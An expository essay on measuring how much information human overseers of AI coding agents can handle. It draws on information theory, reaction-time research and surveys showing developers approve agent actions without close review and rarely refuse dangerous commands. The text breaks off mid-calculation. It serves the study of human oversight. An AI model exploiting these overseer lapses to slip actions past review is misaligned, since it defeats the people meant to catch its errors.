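# Measuring the information load human overseers can handle

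## What would it mean to measure an overseer's information load?

An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting an automated system's errors. Information load loosely means how much that person has to take in and judge. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure it in bits per second, as a difficulty score for a decision, as a rating of mental effort, or as a count of machines per operator. Such measures have a new use now that people supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

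A software developer might have three coding agents running at once, one adding a feature to a website, one looking for a bug on the server, and one writing tests. Every so often an agent stops and asks permission to run a command or change a file. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly work this way, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. Despite their experience, they missed requests for input, failed to notice when an agent had stalled, and lost track of which session was doing what. Even one agent splits a person's attention, because it may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes how people who turn to other work while they wait end up watching both that work and the agent.

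Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Some automation runs continuously while the person checks on it occasionally, and some executes an instruction, reports back and waits. A coding agent does some of both. Supervising it well depends on situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A developer who returns to a session after twenty minutes away has to rebuild that understanding from logs and half-finished code.

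According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans send each action to an automated check by default, so some developers no longer approve every action by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For anyone who does review, the practical question is what number would show that the load is too high. It could be three agents, forty permission requests an hour, or some quantity that isn't displayed on any screen.

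### Three meanings of "load"

Part of the difficulty is that the word covers three different things.

One possible measure is the amount of information a system presents, such as words, commands, alerts and changed lines of code. This is easy to count and can be large. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task. But the count doesn't show how much of that information the overseer takes in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

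Another is the complexity of the judgment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) illustrates how little this depends on length with an agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py". The request is two words long and looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. To judge it properly, the developer would have to open the script and perhaps the files it calls. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. Their answers depended on factors that are mostly absent from the text of the request: the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment the agent was running in.

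The last is workload, which Wickens, quoted in *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, defines as the relation between the demands a task imposes and the operator's ability to meet them. Two people facing the same screen can therefore have different workloads. Researchers measure workload through ratings, behaviour or signals from the body, but they have not fully agreed on what it is. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, call it arguably the most invoked multidimensional construct in their field and acknowledge uncertainty about how to characterise it. Some authors also use the word for the number of tasks to complete in a given time, which *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* distinguishes as "task load".

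In practice, an overseer's load can fall in one of these senses and stay high in another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the whole sample gave both answers, meaning they had less work overall but what remained was hard. (These percentages are rough, because the sample was not meant to be representative and the questions were written for the study rather than taken from a validated scale.) Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard for tracking parallel agents. Participants finished tickets 63% faster, handled one more agent at peak, and reported less tracking effort and less switching between contexts. A scale that asked only about effort would have shown a clear gain, but participants' sense of control over the agents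 and of success in redirecting them did not improve significantly.

### Bits

The bit has the most precise definition of the available units. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) developed the theory behind it for telegraphs and telephones. In this theory, a message carries more information the harder it was to predict. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance carries three, and an event that was certain to happen carries none.

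The average of this quantity over everything a source might produce is its entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) gives the example of a patient with four possible conditions, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the patient's condition if the questioner asks about the most likely one first.

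Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For an overseer, X can be whether an item contains an error, and Y can be the overseer's verdict.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 agent actions, of which 100 contain an error. The reviewer rejects 80 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 45 of the good ones, and accepts everything else. Before any verdict, the uncertainty about a given item is

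H(X) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.

Of the 125 rejected items, 64% are really bad, which leaves 0.943 bits of uncertainty about each. (This is more than before the verdict, because a rejected item could easily be either.) Of the 875 accepted items, only 2.3% are bad, which leaves 0.157 bits. The weighted average is

H(X|Y) = 0.125 × 0.943 + 0.875 × 0.157 = 0.255 bits,

so the verdicts transmit 0.469 − 0.255 = 0.214 bits per item, a little under half of what there was to find out.

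Counting an overseer's correct verdicts can overstate how much information they convey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon imagines a noisy channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally common, and delivers 1 in 100 wrongly. It transmits 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the output had nothing to do with the input, half the symbols would still be right by luck, but no information would get through.

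Channel capacity is the highest mutual information a channel can reach over all possible inputs:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over the probabilities of X

Multiplying the information per item by the number of items per second gives a rate. Shannon proved that with suitable coding a channel can carry information at any rate below its capacity with errors as rare as desired, and that this is impossible above capacity. The idea is attractive for oversight because a person's capacity, if people have one in this sense, would be a real ceiling. A measured rate may be below that ceiling because it also depends on how common bad items are. If the reviewer above always caught 80% of errors and wrongly rejected 5% of good items, they would transmit at most about 0.48 bits per item, when nearly half of all items were bad. With one bad item in ten, the same reviewer would transmit 0.214 bits per item, and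 with one in a hundred, 0.027.

An accept-or-reject verdict can never carry more than one bit, whether the item is a corrected comma or a rewrite of two thousand lines. At six items a minute, the reviewer's verdicts carry about 0.02 bits per second, far below the rates people reach in laboratory tasks, yet the reviewer may be working at full capacity. One could count the bits in the material instead, but entropy depends on what the reader could already predict, and much of an agent's code is predictable to the person who designed the program but not to a new colleague. Sayood (2018) describes the general problem in *Information Theory and Cognition*, noting that information theory deals with whole ensembles of messages, while cognition is concerned with the particular message at hand.

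Bits also don't measure what is at stake. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Benish notes that the death of a patient who had an even chance of survival carries the same amount of information as a coin landing heads. Likewise, a badly named variable and a command that wipes a customer database carry equal information if they are equally likely.

### Errors caught and errors missed

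Most people want an overseer to catch errors. Three quantities describe this. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the overseer wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. The table gives all three quantities for the reviewer above and two invented colleagues. Each reviewer checks 1,000 items in the same amount of time, with a prevalence of 10%.

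| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 40 | 56 |
| Correct items wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 935 | 935 | 956 |
| Bits transmitted per item | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 60 | 44 |

A and B have the same throughput and the same number of correct verdicts, but B lets through three times as many errors. A manager who tracked items per hour, or even accuracy, would see no difference between them. Mutual information distinguishes A from B but not A from C, who transmits practically the same number of bits and misses more than twice as many errors. C never rejects good work, and in the formula this offsets the extra misses.

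The bits in the last comparison follow from the other three quantities. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2023), in *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology*, give a formula which, in the terms used here, amounts to

I = h(q) − P·h(H) − (1 − P)·h(F)

where P is prevalence, H the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, q = P·H + (1 − P)·F the share of items flagged, and h(p) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The formula starts from how varied the verdicts are and subtracts the variation that has nothing to do with whether an item is bad. It can be harsh on a cautious reader. In a simulated prostate-cancer example, Casagrande and colleagues take scans that pick up 95% of cancers and wrongly flag half of the healthy patients. On their scale, where a perfect test scores 1, this gets 0.195. Somebody whose main fear is a missed cancer might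 still prefer it to a test with a better score.

### What a usable measure would have to do

A number that the developer with three agents could plan around has to pass three tests.

A measure of information load should give the same limit across tasks. A limit of three agents doesn't meet this requirement if an overseer can easily follow three agents writing tests but not three agents changing a live database. The bits in the worked example have a similar problem, because they fall eightfold when errors become ten times rarer, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. Casagrande and colleagues address this by averaging over every possible prevalence. That works if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay constant as prevalence changes, but they acknowledge that many studies suggest these rates change.

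Someone should also be able to compute the measure before the work is done, because an employer needs it to decide how many agents to assign to each person. Hit rates and mutual information require somebody to have established which items were actually bad, and a workload rating requires somebody to have done the job. Counts of agents, prompts or words are available beforehand, as are difficulty scores that depend only on the structure of a decision.

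Finally, it should predict when overseers start to miss errors. This is the most important test, and a measure can pass the other two and still fail it. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides relevant evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session, and partway through, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

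So a simple count of requests did track the decline, at least in this setting. The testers were not working on their own code, and each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people and not a record of anyone tiring. Anthropic, which was arguing for its automated check, also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. I find the 17% hardest to reconcile with a load limit. If there were such a limit, people below it would catch most of what they should, but these testers missed five dangerous commands in six before the requests had piled up.

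## How many bits per second can a person process?

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits within a few years of Shannon's paper. In *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), William Hick gave people up to ten lamps, each with its own key, and timed how long they took to press the right key when a lamp lit. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight. In *Stimulus Information as a Determinant of Reaction Time* (1953), Ray Hyman also varied the information without changing the number of lights, by making some lights more frequent than others in one experiment and making each light partly predictable from the one before in another. Average reaction time still rose roughly linearly with entropy.

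Psychologists call this the Hick–Hyman law:

RT = a + b·H

H is the entropy of the signal in bits, which for *n* equally likely signals is log₂ *n*. The constant *a* is the time a person takes when there is nothing to choose, and *b* is the extra time for each bit. The reciprocal of *b* is a rate, so 200 milliseconds per bit means 5 bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives about the same figure for experiments of this kind.

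A more recent experiment shows how the conversion works. In *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton (2013) had ten young adults hold a finger on a home button surrounded by 16 others. Red lights marked the buttons in play, then a green light came on at one of them, and the person had to press the button on the opposite side. The table shows how long they took to lift the finger and the rate in bits per second if one simply divides the bits by that time.

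| Buttons in play | Bits | Reaction time (ms) | Bits ÷ reaction time (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 308 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 384 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 493 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 569 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 600 | 6.7 |

The line that best fits these times has a slope of 77 milliseconds per bit, or 13 bits per second, but every rate in the last column is below 7. The slope leaves out the third of a second that a person needs to see any light and start moving, while the last column divides by the total time. (Hick's own formula used log₂(*n* + 1) because he reasoned that a person must also judge whether any lamp has lit, and the added 1 accounts for much of the fixed time.) The last column is probably the fairer measure for an overseer, because the fixed time recurs with every new item.

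Paul Fitts extended the idea to movement in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System in Controlling the Amplitude of Movement* (1954). Reaching for a small target far away is harder than reaching for a large one nearby, and Fitts expressed the difficulty in bits:

ID = log₂(2D / W)

D is the distance to the target and W is its width, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit of difficulty (ID). Movement time again rises linearly with difficulty, MT = a + b·ID. In the aiming task that Sleimen-Malkoun and colleagues used, a 7-millimetre target was 28 millimetres away in the easiest condition (3 bits) and 448 millimetres away in the hardest (7 bits). The young adults' slope of 105 milliseconds per bit corresponds to 9.5 bits per second. Fourteen older adults, with an average age of 78, managed 6.8 bits per second in aiming and 7.4 in choosing.

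The measured rate also depends on the device a person uses. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with a brain-computer interface. This difference doesn't mean that the interface slowed their thinking tenfold.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister gathered estimates like these from nearly a century of research, added some from competitive games and memory contests, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their leading example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

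2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The last term is surprisingly small, given that a keyboard has dozens of keys. English is so predictable that each new character resolves only about one bit of uncertainty on average, an estimate that goes back to Shannon. The calculation also leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the text.

Their full list, with the reasoning behind each figure, is as follows.

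| Activity | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits studied in 5 minutes |
| Choice reactions | about 5 | lamps and keys, as in Hick's experiment |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 | possible placements per piece × pieces per second |
| StarCraft, professional | 10 | key presses, at no more than 1 bit each |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
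| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 | Fitts's experiments |
| Blindfolded Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits inspected in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits inspected in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 ms |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | information density × speech rate |
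| Recognising objects | 30–50 | pictures named after half a second's view |

The cube and the memory contests address the objection that a typist's fingers, rather than the brain, set the limit. A blindfolded solver studies the cube before turning it, so the study time can be measured separately. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and the record holder needed 5.5 seconds to study his. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both authors, Meister argued from such cases that perception and movement run at matching rates and that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

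Zheng and Meister are most interested in the contrast with the senses. They estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so behaviour uses roughly one bit in every hundred million that arrive. The spread among the figures in their list hardly matters next to a ratio that large, and they describe many of the figures as rough estimates that are probably accurate to within a factor of two. But the figures range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and a tenfold difference matters to somebody deciding whether to give one developer three coding agents or thirty.

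The figure of 10 bits per second also describes people at their best. The New York Times (2024) reported that the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study behind the estimate averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. The estimate also draws on several world records. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that people reach their capacity only under special conditions, such as when a practised professional has clear copy and a good chair, or when a player is in the heat of a competition.

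### How the counting changes the answer

Some of the spread comes from the way each sum treats predictability. Listening to English gets 13 bits per second and speech gets 39. If both numbers were right in the same sense, listeners would miss two thirds of what speakers told them. The listening figure uses one bit per character, which removes nearly all the redundancy of English. The speech figure leaves much of it in, as Zheng and Meister point out, so they expect the true rate to be lower. The typist shows how large this effect can be. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.75 bits and the same typist would be working at 48 bits per second. (Real typists could not keep that up with random letters, because their speed depends on the redundancy and drops steeply without it.)

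The estimate of 40 bits per second for object recognition depends on two other choices, the assumed vocabulary size and the time counted. In the 1956 experiment behind it, 50 people saw a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person named three. The calculation treats each name as a pick from a thousand nouns, worth about 10 bits, so two names in half a second give 40 bits per second. Assuming a vocabulary of ten thousand nouns would raise the rate to 53 bits per second for the same responses. The calculation also counts only the time the drawings were on the screen, whereas choice-reaction experiments count the time until the person responds. If the viewers took two seconds to see and name two drawings, the rate measured that way would be 10 bits per second.

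The problem with the game figures is more ordinary. They are lower in Zheng and Meister's list than their text implies. For Tetris, the text gives 36 possible placements for the most versatile piece and three to four pieces a second, which comes to between 16 and 21 bits per second, but the list has 7. For StarCraft, the text gives 16.7 and the list has 10. These differences would not weaken their argument about a factor of a hundred million, but the list makes the agreement around 10 bits per second look closer than it is.

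Still, differences in how bits are counted don't explain all of the spread. The estimates for typing, listening and reading all assume one bit per character, yet reading is about three or four times faster than typing. Reading is the listed task closest to what an overseer does, and its rate is among the furthest from 10 bits per second.

### Practice and natural responses

Processing rates also vary within a single task. Sleimen-Malkoun and colleagues ran a pilot with six young people on the same box of buttons. When participants pressed the button that lit up, their reaction time rose by 31 milliseconds per bit. When they had to press the opposite button, it rose by 68. The rate fell from 32 to 15 bits per second, though the lights, the buttons and the number of possibilities were the same. The sample was small, but the 31-millisecond figure is close to the 27 milliseconds that an earlier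 review found across nine studies.

Stimulus–response compatibility is how naturally a response fits the signal that calls for it. It was close to its maximum in J. A. Leonard's *Tactual Choice Reactions* (1959), where participants rested their fingers on keys that could vibrate and pressed whichever one they felt buzzing. Their reaction times were practically the same with eight keys as with two. Practice had a similar effect in G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades's *On the Reduction of Choice Reaction Times with Practice* (1959). After tens of thousands of trials, the study's one participant answered as quickly with four alternatives as with two.

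If reaction time doesn't increase with the number of bits, the slope is zero and its inverse, the estimated rate, is infinite. Dividing the bits by the whole reaction time gives a finite rate, but it still isn't constant. Somebody who responds to any of eight possible buzzes in a quarter of a second transmits 12 bits per second, but with two possible buzzes and the same reaction time, the rate is 4 bits per second. The rate in this task seems to depend mainly on how many fingers the experimenter chooses to stimulate.

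One explanation is that practised responses no longer involve weighing the alternatives. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) models the brain as having a slow system that works out the consequences of an action and a fast one that relies on values learned from past experience. Working out each option takes time, and the model does it only when better knowledge of that option is worth more than the reward lost by waiting. Early in training, the model has a lot to work out, so more choices mean longer reaction times. Later, the stored values are good enough to rely on without working out each option. This fits the behaviour of rats in a maze, which at first pause where the path divides and look back and forth, but mostly stop doing so after long training.

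Animals trained for a long time to work for a food keep working for it out of habit even after experimenters pair the food with sickness, whereas moderately trained animals work less. If approving an agent's requests becomes the same kind of habit, a developer could approve them faster while becoming less likely to notice one that differs. The developer's measured bits per second would still be high as long as nearly every request was harmless. This is a conjecture from a model of reward learning, but it is consistent with the low refusal rates among Anthropic's testers who had already answered many requests.

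The rate also depends on how predictable the target is. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick. People can anticipate a target that moves smoothly back and forth, so they need little new information to follow it. Lam and Zénon tried to isolate the part of the tracking that came from fresh observation. They first estimated each person's delay between seeing and moving, which was about a quarter of a second for ten of the 11. They then calculated how much the target's position one delay earlier revealed about the hand's present position, beyond what the hand's own earlier movements revealed. The result ranged from 1 bit per second for the most predictable targets to 12 for the least predictable.

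Lam and Zénon conclude that people adjust their effort according to what they gain from it, which seems to contradict a constant rate. But their result is compatible with a ceiling somewhere above 12 bits per second. A predictable target offers little new information, and even a skilled typist transmits almost none when copying a page that repeats one letter. A low measured rate can therefore mean that the person is at the limit or that there was very little to take in, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Most overseers of reliable automation probably spend much of their time with very little to take in.

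### Items and bits

The best-known number for human limits comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which discusses two limits and argues that they are of different kinds. *Artificial Stupidity* repeats the popular version, which reduces this to the claim that people can hold about seven concepts in working memory.

One limit concerns absolute judgment, in which a person hears a single tone, for example, and has to say which of a known set it was. People do this almost perfectly with two or three tones and begin to confuse them at around six. Adding more tones doesn't increase the information transmitted, which stays at about 2.5 bits, because people make enough extra mistakes to offset the greater variety. The figure is similar for loudness and slightly lower for the saltiness of water. These figures are bits per judgment, not bits per second. The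 limit can rise when the things to be judged differ in more ways. With tones that varied in six respects at once, listeners transmitted about 7 bits, enough to tell about 150 sounds apart.

The other limit is on immediate memory, and it isn't a fixed number of bits. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which at 3.3 bits each makes 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they should also manage 23 binary digits, or two or three words picked at random from a list of a thousand. They actually manage about nine binary digits (9 bits) and about five words (50 bits). The number of items stays roughly steady. Miller called these items chunks, and a chunk can hold many bits if a person has learned to group information. Someone who learns to turn each group of binary digits into a single number can repeat back about 40 binary digits.

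The memory contests that Zheng and Meister discuss show something similar. The record for binary digits comes to 4.9 digits a second, and the record for a deck of cards to 4.1 cards a second. These rates are close in items but differ more than threefold in bits, because a card's place in a shuffled deck carries over 4 bits on average and a binary digit carries one. The comparison is crude, since the contests last for different lengths of time and memory champions recode what they see, but it suggests that a record in bits depends a good deal on the material being memorized.

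An overseer's screen doesn't show where one chunk ends and the next begins. The program's designer might see forty changed files as a single item, "the new login system", while a new colleague might see a dozen separate items. A rule of three agents per person limits the number of sessions, but the number of chunks in a session can vary just as much.

### Is 10 too low, or too high?

Zheng and Meister's critics mostly think their figure is too low. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

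Zheng and Meister had already considered a related objection, that people unconsciously absorb far more than they can report. Their counterexample is an experiment with kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems partly rewired to match. If the kittens learned perfectly that lines now came in a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180, they gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, over their whole upbringing. This is a clever argument about learning, but it doesn't reduce the information needed to catch one's balance.

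Their definition of the rate excludes balance, because it counts only differences in behaviour that matter to a stated task. They assign fast sensory and motor signals to what they call the "outer brain", as opposed to the "inner brain" that makes decisions. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates this division with the Rubik's cube. A solver chooses which face to turn perhaps a few times a second. Each turn also takes many fine adjustments in grip, muscle and touch, but these add nothing to the count because they all carry out the same choice. Jiang also cautions that estimates from behaviour allow for a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head, whose size nobody has measured.

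The disagreement is largely about which brain activity to count. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, calling the argument there "pretty airtight". An overseer's judgments are mostly conscious tasks, and the capacity the brain uses to maintain posture is not available for reading code.

The figure may even be too high for some kinds of thinking. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Tingting Wu, Jin Fan and colleagues, 2016) estimates that cognitive control has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. Cognitive control here means directing attention and settling conflicts between signals, which is a large part of reviewing somebody else's work. The researchers briefly showed people small groups of arrows and asked which way the majority pointed. They varied how mixed the arrows were and how long they stayed visible,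 then estimated capacity from the drop in accuracy. The estimate depends on a model, because an answer of "left" or "right" carries at most one bit and the rest of the count comes from assumptions about how much work each display requires.

### Does the limit hold across tasks?

No figure in bits per second stays the same from one task to the next, so none is usable as a limit. Estimates range from 1 to about 50 bits per second. Changing how well the response matches the signal can double the rate on the same apparatus, and practice can nearly eliminate the slope from which Hick's rate is calculated. Even when bits are counted the same way, reading is about three times as fast as typing. These measurements would disagree even if Shannon's theorems applied to single choices, which is itself uncertain.

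The order of magnitude does hold up. Nobody in these studies, including world champions, makes task-relevant choices at hundreds of bits per second. A plan that required one person to make a hundred separate eight-way decisions a second would fail, because it would need 300 bits per second. The evidence that people decide about one thing at a time also seems fairly solid. Zheng and Meister cite the delay that appears whenever two tasks compete for a decision, and note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. A developer supervising three agents therefore has to divide one stream of decisions among them.

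That rules out very little anyone would propose. The reviewer in the earlier example produced about 0.02 bits per second, some 500 times less than the typist. To compare that reviewer with a limit of 10 bits per second, one would have to count the information the reviewer had to read, remember and rule out before each verdict.

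## Is a person a communication channel in Shannon's sense?

Estimates in bits per second rest on an analogy between a person and a communication channel, with lamps or words as the input and key presses as the output. Psychologists eagerly adopted this analogy in the early 1950s. But according to the engineer Myron Tribus, Shannon said in a private conversation in 1961 that he considered applications of his work outside communication theory suspect.

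The doubts concern the mathematics' assumptions. Lee Cronbach's *On the Non-Rational Application of Information Measures in Psychology* (1955) warned against misusing the mathematics, and it seems to be the source of four conditions listed in Laming's *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010). First, the theory deals with the set of possible messages rather than with anyone's certainty. Second, the receiver knows the probabilities of the source. Third, messages are infinitely long, and storage somewhere along the line allows unlimited delay. Fourth, all errors are equally important. Few of these conditions hold for someone checking an AI agent's work, although some violations matter more than others.

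### One item at a time

Donald Laming tried harder than most to make the analogy work, including in his book *Information Theory of Choice-Reaction Times* (1968), but he later said that unpublished results had shown the idea to be hopeless. His main objection is that people in a reaction-time experiment respond to single signals rather than long messages, and that this "affords no opportunity for the sophisticated coding on which Shannon's theorem depends".

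To see what the coding does, suppose a clerk has to report which items in a queue are bad, using only zeros and ones, and one item in ten is bad. The uncertainty is 0.469 bits per item, but a clerk who reports on each item before seeing the next has to send at least one symbol per item. A clerk who waits for three items can send a single symbol when all three are good, which happens 72.9% of the time, and longer strings otherwise. This lowers the average to 0.53 symbols per item, and larger batches bring it closer to 0.469. To achieve this, the clerk has to wait and remember the earlier items while new ones arrive.

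People can't do much coding in batches because they lose track after two or three items. Laming reproduces results from a task in which people had to respond either to the current signal or to an earlier one. Sailors were always right about the current signal and 99.4% right about the one before it, but only 86% right two signals back and 55% right three back. Students did somewhat better, at 70% for three back.

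The objection doesn't affect mutual information, which can be calculated from a table of what a person saw and how they answered. Capacity also remains an upper bound for someone who can't use the coding that Shannon's theorem relies on. But the objection removes the reason to expect people to get near that bound. Hick's argument assumed that they were at or near capacity, and without that assumption the slope of his line can't be taken as a measure of capacity.

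People's reaction times grow with the logarithm of the number of choices (Hick's law), which is puzzling if people aren't efficient channels. Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, offer an explanation that needs no elaborate code. They simulated nerve cells that each fired at random about 10 times a second. Each possible message made one cell fire faster, by 18 spikes a second in the run that tested Hick's law. A decoder given this scheme counted the spikes, kept updating the probability of each message, and stopped when its uncertainty fell to half a bit. Over 2,000 simulated transmissions, the average decoding time rose with the logarithm of the number of possible messages, even though the decoder handled one message at a time.

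Christie and colleagues call this a toy model, and they compared only the general shape of its results with human data. Still, it shows that the law can appear without efficient coding. It doesn't support the idea that the slope reveals a capacity, because in the simulation stronger signals shorten the decoding time and a stricter standard of certainty lengthens it. An overseer's response times presumably also depend partly on how sure they decide to be before clicking "approve".

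### What counts as a message

Calculating entropy requires listing the possible events and their probabilities. Hick could do this because he chose the lamps, but a developer can't do it for a coding agent, which might run any command, edit any file, or behave differently after the next model update. If the developer expects the agent to touch the payment system once in a thousand tasks, the event carries about 10 bits when it happens. If the developer expects it once in a million tasks, it carries about 20. An action to which the developer assigned zero probability would carry infinitely many bits.

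Even Hick's lamps had this problem to some extent. Christie and colleagues point out that his logarithmic pattern appeared only after practice, and his first experiment involved at least 8,000 practice trials. At first, people responded as if there were many more than ten possibilities, even though they knew there were only ten lamps. In the simulation, the decoder's beliefs about the messages matter, not the messages' true frequencies, so Christie and colleagues describe entropy as subjective. In the same way, code has more entropy for a new colleague who can't predict it than for its designer, who can.

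One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an item contains an error. There are then only two possibilities, and past reviews can supply their probabilities. But the number of bits now depends on the question. Laming says that data are absolute, while information is always relative to the hypotheses one wants to tell apart. Suppose half of an agent's code changes fail to do what the developer asked, and one in a thousand leaks a password. Finding out whether a change works gives 1 bit on average. Finding out whether it leaks a password gives only 0.011 bits, although the reviewer has to read the same lines and may well need longer.

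The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce saw a different problem. He argued in 2003 that the messages in Shannon's theory have no internal structure, so any one could stand in for any other, whereas the things people perceive resemble each other to different degrees. Laming's data on loudness illustrate this. Listeners had to identify which of ten tones, spaced 2 decibels apart, they had heard. They made 822 mistakes, and in 702 of them they named a tone next to the right one. Luce also noted that answers in such experiments depend on the previous tone, more strongly when the two tones are close.

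The formula for mutual information doesn't account for whether answers are correct. If the listeners had consistently used the labels backwards, calling the softest tone the loudest, they would have transmitted exactly as many bits while getting nearly every answer wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example rejected 80 of 100 bad items and 45 of 900 good ones. A reviewer who did the reverse, accepting those 125 items and rejecting all the others, would transmit the same 0.214 bits per item while letting through 80 errors and blocking 855 pieces of good work. In a communication system, the receiver can fix reversed labels by swapping them back, but this can't undo a command that an agent has already run.

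Luce allowed that structure mostly drops out when there are only two stimuli, which makes the yes-or-no question attractive again. But structure still affects how hard the overseer's judgment is, even when the calculation leaves it out. A dangerous command that differs from a routine one by a single character counts as one bad item, the same as an obviously dangerous one.

### Putting a price on errors

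Cronbach's point that measures in bits count all errors as equally important is the most serious for oversight. If harmless typos and deleted databases are equally common, a reviewer who catches every typo and no deletion transmits as many bits as one who catches every deletion and no typo.

Shannon also developed rate-distortion theory, which takes the consequences of errors into account. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes it as a method for finding the channel that minimizes losses from errors, or maximizes rewards, when the information rate is limited. Researchers have applied it to perception, visual memory and how switching between tasks impairs performance, among other things.

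The version for decisions fits on one line. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, consider someone who sees a situation *w*, chooses an action *a* and receives a value V(w,a). If every bit of information has a price *c*, the person should choose the probabilities p(a|w) that

maximise E[V(w,a)] − c · I(W;A)

where E is the average over situations and actions, and I(W;A) is the mutual information between them. The solution is

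p(a|w) = p(a) · 2^(V(w,a)/c) / Z(w)

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a overall, and Z(w) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The person starts from a habit, p(a), and shifts towards the actions that work best in the current situation. The shift is larger when information takes less effort to process.

Take an overseer who can approve or reject, with one bad action in ten. A correct verdict costs nothing, rejecting a harmless action costs 1 point, approving a bad one costs 3 points, and each bit costs 1 point. Solving the equations gives an overall rejection rate of 1/14. When the action is bad, rejecting has a weight of 1/14, and approving has a weight of 13/14 × 2⁻³ = 13/112. Therefore

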